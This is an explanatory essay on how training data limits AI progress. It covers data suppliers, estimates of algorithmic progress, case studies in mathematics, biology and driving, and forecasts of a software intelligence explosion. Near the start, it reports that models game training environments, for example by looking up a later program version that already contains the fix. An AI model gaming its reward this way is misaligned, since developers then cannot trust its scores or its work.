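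These figures leave out the data that companies make themselves. Transformer cites some guesses that generating data takes about 20% of a company's computing. OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026, and 20% of that would be nearly $4 billion.

### How long an environment takes to build

Published accounts give prices much more often than building times. Barber and Denain report no time for a single environment, and SemiAnalysis says only that copying websites takes a lot of routine programming, which can be slow enough that AI companies outsource it. As a rough guess from the prices, if skilled labour costs $100 an hour and makes up the whole price, a $20,000 replica would take one person 200 hours, or five weeks, and a $300,000 replica would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half. A team could finish either sooner, and hundreds of teams could work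 at once.

Quality control is harder to speed up. Models find ways to earn a high score without doing the task. In a coding environment, for example, a model may look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. The builders close one loophole, run the model again and look for the next. These rounds have to happen in sequence, so extra staff can't speed them up as they can with separate tasks.

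A task's difficulty also has to suit the model. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a 2% success rate, a model has a 73% chance of getting at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace the task with a harder one, so a model that improves quickly also uses up its tasks quickly. The blogger willdepue believes hard tasks with gradable answers are already running short.

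Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. McIntyre considers the experts themselves scarce, because his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems. He told Transformer that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop". Poor tasks also waste computing power. Mechanize, another supplier, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

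### Measuring software progress

To tell whether such data explain recent gains, researchers need a measure of progress that excludes the effect of extra hardware. They usually define software progress as the fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If training a model to a certain test score takes 10²⁴ operations one year and 2.5 × 10²³ the next, software progress was fourfold that year. People often call this "algorithmic progress", but better training data also reduce the computation needed.

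*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three similar estimates, which imply that the computation needed halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months, a three- or fourfold improvement each year. But Anson Ho, one of the researchers behind the forecast for text, reviewed a wider set of estimates for Epoch AI in 2026 and found error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

One reason is that some methods fit a line through very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that were the normal monthly rate, software would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. Other methods use larger datasets but make stronger assumptions. Ho's own earlier model assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill argues that this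 assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Training after the first stage is also hard to include in any of the estimates, because companies publish little about how much computing it uses. Developers may also prepare their models for the tests that researchers use to compare them. Ho nevertheless thinks progress is fast. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

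### Millidge's case for better data

If software had become ten times more efficient each year, it would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) attributes most of the recent improvement in language models to data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. He also cites spending on data suppliers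 as evidence, but warns that his argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed measurement.

Ho finds the argument plausible, especially for distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability and used 3% as much training computation. Studies normally leave out the computation that trained the teacher, so distillation shows up as a large gain in efficiency. But Ho doubts that data can explain all the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. When he tried to separate the causes himself, his results mostly pointed to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed them.

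### An experiment with old and new data

Millidge suggested settling the matter by training old and new model designs on both old and new data. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of this kind. His team took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

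At the largest computing budget, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. These gains overlap considerably when measured in computing power. Multiplied together, they would equal a 44-fold increase, but the team puts the combined improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

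The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. Grok 4's training run is estimated to be fifty million times the size of the experiment's largest. Patel's team suspects that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that would not appear in small runs. The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English.

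### Gains that grow with computing power

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer another explanation for the rapid measured progress. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

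But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower, harder one. Extending the trends to the computing levels of 2023 implies a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and quantity of text contributes a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. So measured progress could look fast every year without a steady supply of new ideas, because companies kept getting more out of a few old ones as their computers grew.

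Ho takes this seriously but points out that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. The figures he discussed implied a total gain of over 20,000-fold, and the later estimate was 3,360-fold, which shows how sensitive the method is. He also notes that the implied rate of 2.23-fold a year is well below his own guess, and that the study does not measure gains from better data or later training.

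Gundlach and colleagues left gains from better data out of their total because they considered the published estimates, at most threefold, too uncertain. They also scored models by how well they predicted web text, which is a poor way to detect such gains. A model trained on mathematics problems might predict web text worse while becoming much better at mathematics. Their results therefore do not contradict Millidge's claim about test scores. Ho thinks that data and scale both matter, but that better data are the more likely explanation for the most recent gains, since capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation.

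### Better data without new observations

Even if data explain most of the progress, it may not have required new outside data. In Patel's experiment, most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. By the usual rule, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already had about 9 billion. The small models probably gained from training on better pages rather than from having more of them.

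Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel's team that a system that already had the archive could have made many of those selections itself, by training small models on different samples and comparing the results. The system would still need a standard for judging the results, which in these experiments came from benchmarks written by people.

A measured gain from "better data" can also include gains from distillation, which adds no new observations, and from expert demonstrations, which may contain knowledge nobody had written down. The published estimates do not separate these sources.

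### Rising scores while text grew scarce

Capabilities kept improving in 2025 and 2026, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 about 8 points above GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the highest of any model. Tom Davidson of Forethought believes that a shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning compensated for it.

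This is good evidence that AI can improve without a matching increase in fresh web text, but much weaker evidence that it can improve without outside data, because developers replaced web text with other outside sources. A task written by a biologist, or a grader based on what an accountant considers a correct report, may contain information that the model could not have worked out.

Computing power also grew. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. The final training run uses only a small share of research computing at the three companies Epoch AI examined, OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, so a company could run many more experiments without enlarging its final run. A proper test would compare developers who bought new expert data with developers who did not, while holding computing constant, but the companies' records don't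 include such a comparison.

Benchmarks may also favour the methods that replaced web text, because developers build tasks that programs can grade and benchmarks contain many such tasks.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems could improve training data faster if they did more of the research themselves. Measures of how far this has gone are still crude. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A year of such growth would multiply usage about 4,000 times, so the rate cannot last long. Usage may also have little to do with how much the researchers discover. A researcher who runs twenty agents on a problem that one could have solved increases usage without speeding up the research.

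Forethought uses a more demanding standard, under which AI reaches parity when a company's AI systems alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers could without any AI developed after 2020. Usage figures don't show how close a company is to parity, because people still choose many of the questions and judge the results. OpenAI's target date for an autonomous AI researcher is March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis.

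Automation may also help with some kinds of data much sooner than others. An AI that can run experiments could test thousands of ways to filter a web archive without asking anyone for new information. But for the tasks that developers now buy, Barber and Denain's interviewees valued subject knowledge and experience with the latest models more than machine learning skill, so a system that writes excellent training code may still have to ask an accountant how her firm handles an unusual invoice.

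## Cases from mathematics, biology and driving

Some feedback takes a minute to get, as when an accountant explains an unusual invoice, and some takes years. Getting it can also put people in danger. AI systems already do difficult work in mathematics, biology and driving, but these fields differ greatly in how a system finds out that it was wrong. The times below are rough.

| Field | Source of feedback | Length of one round | Cost of an error |
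|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker, or expert readers | Hours with a checker, months or years with readers | Wasted reading time, a withdrawn paper |
| Biology | Cells, animals or patients | Days for bacteria, years for many clinical trials | Wasted materials, or harm to patients |
| Driving | Simulators and public roads | Seconds in a simulator, months or more on roads | Possibly a death |

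A case report can trace the facts behind one result to their sources. But nobody reruns the discovery with some of those facts removed, so we can't tell from case reports how often a better learner could have reached the same result without them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims, including proofs of the Unique Games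 Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI also published many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a machine-checked proof and 216 do not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about 50% were published without full verification, but that figure may be based on a different count.

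OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal proof.

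Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it depends on how many of the papers anyone has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification, which are slow to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also got a response from ChatGPT describing one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination, but that is little evidence either way, since language models can misjudge proofs.

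A Lean proof removes most of this uncertainty, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims that every number of a certain kind has some property, but the formal version defines that kind incorrectly, so that no number meets the definition. The formal statement is then true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the paper's claim remains open. Catching this error requires reading the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

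The checker is fast enough that it need not delay the research. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalization and verification took another 17. For an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The gaps in the October release therefore reflect unfinished work, and more computation could in principle fill them without new observations.

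It is harder to say how much outside data helped the model find its arguments. It had presumably learned from much of human mathematics. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Lean cannot help resolve this dispute because it does not check where a proof's ideas came from. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help show where computation alone is not enough.

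### The enzyme system that Claude found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats.

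About 950 copies of Claude searched a database with 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates, and wrote reports on 20. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent read the sequence as plain text and noticed a repeating pattern. The instructions had not mentioned repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The agent then counted the repeats, measured their spacing and compared them with known systems.

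Biologists had already described the enzyme itself. Most of what Anthropic added came from records that other people had made:

| Finding | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Some large viruses carry the enzyme's gene | Earlier studies |
| Repeats and a partner gene lie beside it | Stored DNA sequences, which Claude read |
| The repeats yield many short RNA molecules during infection | An experiment that other scientists published in 2022 |
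| The repeats yield short RNA molecules in *E. coli*, without the virus | Anthropic's laboratory |
| The enzyme is active, uses these molecules, or edits genes | No evidence yet |

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) explains the third and fourth rows. The 2022 researchers had recorded the RNA that bacteria produced at different stages of an infection, but had not studied ART. Their data showed that the repeats were very active, accounting for up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found short RNA molecules. Human scientists carried out all the experiments.

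Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude did not train on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access those conversations.

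Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he could not prove it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says a model may have trained on his findings. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

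The strongest evidence for Anthropic's account is in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. The researchers examined the agents' records and found that Claude had identified the system by reading the DNA directly. They also traced the recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably recognized the repeats in the sequence it was reading, but there is less evidence about why the search reached that sequence. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with the preprint.

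In the dispute over who was first, Mestre says his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic used. If so, two groups found the same thing in a published dataset whose creators had been looking for something else. This supports JGWeissman's argument that people fail to draw all the conclusions their data allow, and a self-modifying AI could probably find much more in existing archives. But the archives exist because people collected and sequenced samples, and they don't show what ART does.

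### Testing what a model proposes

Anthropic's work on protein design gives some idea of how far prediction can replace experiments. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked when tested. If one design in five works, a laboratory that tests ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works. But the success rate varied from 90% for some targets to 0% for others, and without tests nobody would know which targets had working designs.

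Robots can run such tests in large numbers. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders. It examines the product with X-rays, and software interprets the result and chooses the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials. The lab's observations were real, but its software had often misread the X-ray patterns, which made it an unreliable judge, much like the drifting judge models in the self-training experiments.

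A more recent laboratory was much faster. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots ran them in six rounds of about 6,000 each. The best recipe cut the cost of the protein by 40%. In the formula from the first section, the robots made *m* very large, so the total time depended on the number of rounds and how long each one took. Cell-free reactions suit this approach because thousands of small samples can react side by side.

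In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed several limits on what extra intelligence can achieve, including the need for data and the speed of the outside world. His examples, particle physics and the pace at which cells and animals live, were much the same as Kelly's. He added that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

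Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thought intelligence would gradually find ways around the limits, for instance through better measurements or laboratory tests that replace work on live animals. One of his arguments was that biologists had known of CRISPR's repeats since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a general editing tool. He thought more and better researchers would have made the connection sooner. ART is a small test of this view. Claude found the ART repeats in less than a day, but their function is still unknown, and Anthropic's scientists will have to work it out in the laboratory.

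He forecasts that biology would progress about ten times as fast, but this depends on how much of the present delay is unavoidable waiting. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with two spent waiting for cells and patients and eight spent on planning, analysis and poorly chosen experiments. Eliminating the eight years makes the project five times as fast. If the waiting takes five years, intelligence can at most double the speed unless it also shortens the waiting. We can't tell from the enzyme case or the automated laboratories which proportion is typical.

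### Twenty hours of driving practice

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported in February 2026 that its cars had travelled nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, which is over 300,000 times the teenager's distance. It had also driven billions of miles in simulation.

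Davidson uses the teenager as evidence that far better sample efficiency is possible. It probably is, but the figures make the difference look larger than it is. Most of Waymo's road miles came from carrying passengers, so they do not measure how much practice its software needed. The teenager's 20 hours leave out 16 years of outside data about how objects move and how people behave. Society also tolerates a higher crash rate from new drivers than it would from a taxi company.

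Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of sudden leaps in AI, use self-driving cars to argue that learning in the world will stay slow. As Transformer describes their case study, the technology followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical considerations limited the speed of each round of learning. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but a self-driving car's mistakes can injure pedestrians, so developers have to test each version cautiously before letting it gather more experience.

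Simulators weaken this argument, because a simulated car can crash any number of times. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving program entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. A single machine with eight chips could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. The training used no human driving data, yet the program outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks, including scenes recorded on real roads. However, the simulator supplied the positions of other vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. The researchers did not test the program in a real car.

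Learned simulators are meant to supply the missing part. They learn from recordings how scenes look and change, and can then generate new ones. In February 2026 Waymo described one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's simulator produces camera images and laser measurements, and it can show situations that the company's cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

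According to Transformer, sceptics think current models do not understand messy environments well enough to generate data about them, and will not until they have such data. But a simulator can be useful without being right about everything. Developers can compare its predictions with what happens on the road, correct the largest errors, and train the car again. The simulated drivers' behaviour is still based on recordings, so if drivers in a new city treat an amber light differently, the simulator will be wrong until somebody records them.

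So simulation speeds up practice much more than it speeds up the final test. Suppose that human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a company wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as people, the chance of no death in *n* miles would be about e^(−*pn*), where *p* is 1.09 per 100 million. This chance falls to 5% when

n = ln 20 / p ≈ 275 million miles

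Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They noted that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A fleet of 2,500 would take six months. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be estimated from fewer miles, though a car that avoids minor crashes might still handle rare, deadly situations badly.

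The learning rule does not affect this calculation, so a car that had mastered driving in 20 hours would need just as many miles to demonstrate its safety in this way as one that had practised for a century. Rewriting the software also makes the earlier evidence less relevant, because those miles tested different software. A company can replay old recordings to check that the new version makes similar decisions, which helps if the changes are small. But a self-modifying system that redesigned its driving software every week would need about 65,000 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, to complete 275 million miles with one version.

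## Forecasts: how much the need for data would slow self-improvement

If AI progress in general depended on tests as slow as those for self-driving cars, a self-modifying system would soon improve only as fast as the tests allowed. Forecasters disagree about how often that would happen. Some expect the need for data to delay self-improvement by months, and others by years.

### The returns parameter

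Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether AI research done entirely by AI, on a fixed stock of chips, would get faster and faster, which they call a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including developers' methods for obtaining good training data.

Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds progress up. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which slows it down. The returns parameter, *r*, compares the two effects by counting how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles roughly every six months for language models. If research effort doubles every year, that makes *r* 2.

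Let A be the efficiency of the software, R the research effort and *g* the growth rate of A. In a simple version of the model,

g = c × R × A^(−1/r)

where *c* is a constant and the last factor represents ideas getting harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

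A^(1 − 1/r)

If *r* is 2, the exponent is ½, so a fourfold improvement in software doubles the growth rate, and the next fourfold improvement takes half as long. If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is ½, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. Progress accelerates only when *r* is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software seemed to be improving faster than research effort was growing.

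That estimate could be too high because of the need for data. Part of the past improvement came from developers finding better data, which an AI might find harder to do on its own. Some improvements also work better when models train with more computing power and more data. Davidson suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve *r*. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and there would be no explosion. He considers this quite plausible but classes it as a shortage of computing power, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats as a separate objection. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize.

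### Davidson's forecast

In the September 2026 Forethought essay, Davidson divides the future into three phases. First, developers keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. Second, an intelligence explosion happens inside data centres. Third, AI learns the many jobs in the rest of the economy.

He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, companies may have to build training data for most AI research tasks, perhaps by recording their researchers' screens.

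In his scheme, the explosion begins when AI matches a company's human researchers. By then, people and AI together would supply perhaps ten times as much intellectual labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast.

Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much at this stage. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and with a fixed stock of chips they could not train on vastly more data anyway. He expects the data's coverage and quality to cause more trouble.

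He calls the coverage problem the paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for it, and the system might fall behind human researchers in using its own invention. It could describe the invention in a few papers, but those would not be enough for a learner that needs many examples. It would have to either use computing power to produce a large and varied set of examples or improve its sample efficiency. Once it learns as efficiently as people do, the tax disappears. It might even have an advantage, since thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once, while no person would have long experience with it.

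A reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter version suggested that good judgement at a moving research frontier may itself require learning from few examples. If so, an explosion could not start until AI had roughly human sample efficiency, and so could not be how AI reached it. Davidson partly answers this in his notes, where he says that at parity people would still do the parts of the research for which data are scarce. Without people, AI would have to compensate with constant testing and very long thought, and he expects its advantages elsewhere to make up for that.

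The quality problem concerns the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Up to that ceiling, a company can improve its data by filtering out bad text or paying a banker to demonstrate a task, but beyond it the system has to create examples better than any it has seen. For instance, it might think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, since experts already build tasks they can grade but could not solve themselves.

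Davidson admits that the ceiling is a vague concept. In some fields the data may already be close to it, and if progress there has not slowed, the effect must be small. He also considers whether improving data gets steadily harder as the data approaches the ceiling. Past rates of progress would then already reflect that difficulty, and *r* would rise once the data passed the ceiling. This assumes that the difficulty stops growing above the ceiling. Davidson leans towards a sudden, one-time slowdown instead.

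He would be surprised if these problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than calculation, and it covers only the second phase.

### A thousand workers for four months

Davidson expects that by the end of the explosion, AI will learn real jobs from as little data as people need, or less. The improvement could come from better training algorithms, from learning on the job without changing the AI's weights, from synthetic data, or from a new approach. He is least sure about training algorithms, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far.

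The AI would still need data from each job. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in every occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras. In four months they would produce about 333 years of experience in each occupation, which he rounds to 300. For jobs that only one person does, the AI would have to learn from that person, as an apprentice does.

The recordings total three hundred years, but none lasts longer than four months. That is too short to show the outcome of some work, such as recruiting. A recording shows whom a recruiter hired, but not whether the new employee was any good two years later. Old personnel files could fill some of the gap, since they record past decisions whose results are now known. Four months may be plenty for a call-centre worker, who usually finds out within minutes whether a caller is satisfied.

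The recordings would also overlap. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may do the same work, and the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. Likewise, the thousandth recording of a routine invoice teaches much less than the first, though a large sample is more likely to include unusual invoices.

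Davidson worries more that companies will refuse to share their private data, since it may keep them ahead of competitors. An AI company could offer a high price, but that may not be enough. He imagines three companies that make bread, butter and cheese, each earning $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the sandwich industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would take $4 of that because it controlled the scarce ingredient. The two sellers would be left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with. Even if all three agreed to sell, at least one would receive no more than $3 and could get $4 by holding out.

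He is not sure how realistic this is, and he thinks exclusive agreements could avoid the problem. A company could have an AI trained on its data solely for its own use, so competitors would not benefit. Overall, he guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

### Reed's forecast

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He thinks an AI isolated in a data centre would keep improving at its own tests but make little progress at anything else.

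Reed argues that models become good at what they have had a chance to practise, and that for most jobs the practice material does not exist. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. A biography of a president describes the job but does not record the thousands of decisions it involved. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to program as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are in that position now. Even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would not help where there are no examples to learn from.

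Two of Reed's examples give his argument less support than it needs. He compares current training to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games, and he notes that Claude gives fluent advice about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly. Both examples illustrate the difference between talking and doing well, but a system could learn the rules of either game from text and then practise against itself, without being deployed. Closing an investment deal, another of his examples, has no rulebook from which a system could build a practice partner.

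Reed gives two reasons why simulation cannot supply the missing data. First, a system that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether it is improving at it. As a small example, he notes that automatic tests accept much code that maintainers would reject. Second, he argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets generate information that did not exist beforehand. Customers discover what they want partly by choosing, so a simulator has nothing to copy until they choose. Reed compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He prepares for weeks, but his plans are usually useless within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

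A system needs contact with customers, but that contact doesn't have to be slow. An online shop, for example, can compare two prices in a day. Testing a drone design takes much longer because the drone has to fly, and a manager's strategy may take years to succeed or fail.

Reed also considers a system that leaves the data centre with little knowledge but a superb ability to learn as it goes. He doubts that AI researchers could design such a system without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Davidson proposes that researchers develop a learning rule on some digital tasks, such as coding, then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software and *World of Warcraft*, and on a few real jobs. A rule that transferred across all of these would probably transfer further, though the experiments so far have not included tasks with slow or expensive feedback, where Reed's objection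 is strongest.

He points out that suppliers of training environments fix failures one at a time. At Mechanize, he says, one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure in a leading model. This is evidence that current training generalizes poorly. Progress could still be fast, since a thousand engineers or AI systems could correct a thousand failures in the same week. But they would have to know about the failures, and many might appear only when people used the model for real work.

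Reed's essay is mainly about the world outside AI research, and he accepts that coding is an exception because companies such as Anthropic use their own products. But he told Transformer that the need for data would also slow AI research itself. His example was TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Even if every employee wore a camera, described the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin. The first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use the new kind of data. He expects many such small delays to stretch the takeoff by several years. The example works well for the economy as a whole, but a software intelligence explosion, by definition, does not depend on making more chips.

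Reed also does not think superintelligence is impossible. He expects AI companies to advance one industry at a time, perhaps by running businesses themselves to get the data, and he doubts the world will look remotely normal in 50 years.

### Patel, Rein and Bradley

Dwarkesh Patel, whose team compared old and new training data, holds a view closer to Reed's. Transformer quotes him as expecting models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of someone doing a task. Patel also describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves by working throughout the economy.

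Part of Patel's evidence is that the companies pay to train their models in one skill after another. They would have less reason to do this if they expected the models soon to learn new jobs as people do. Reed reports that Patel therefore infers that the companies expect generalization to remain poor. This spending is good evidence about current learning rules but weaker evidence about a future rule, because a company that expected a breakthrough in three years would still want a product to sell this year.

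At the other extreme, David Rein conjectures that an ideal algorithm could reach superintelligence on existing data. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because a system could be far better than people at reasoning and designing experiments without knowing the results of experiments that nobody has run. Existing data may well be enough if superintelligence means that kind of ability, but almost certainly not if it means already being better than every expert at every job.

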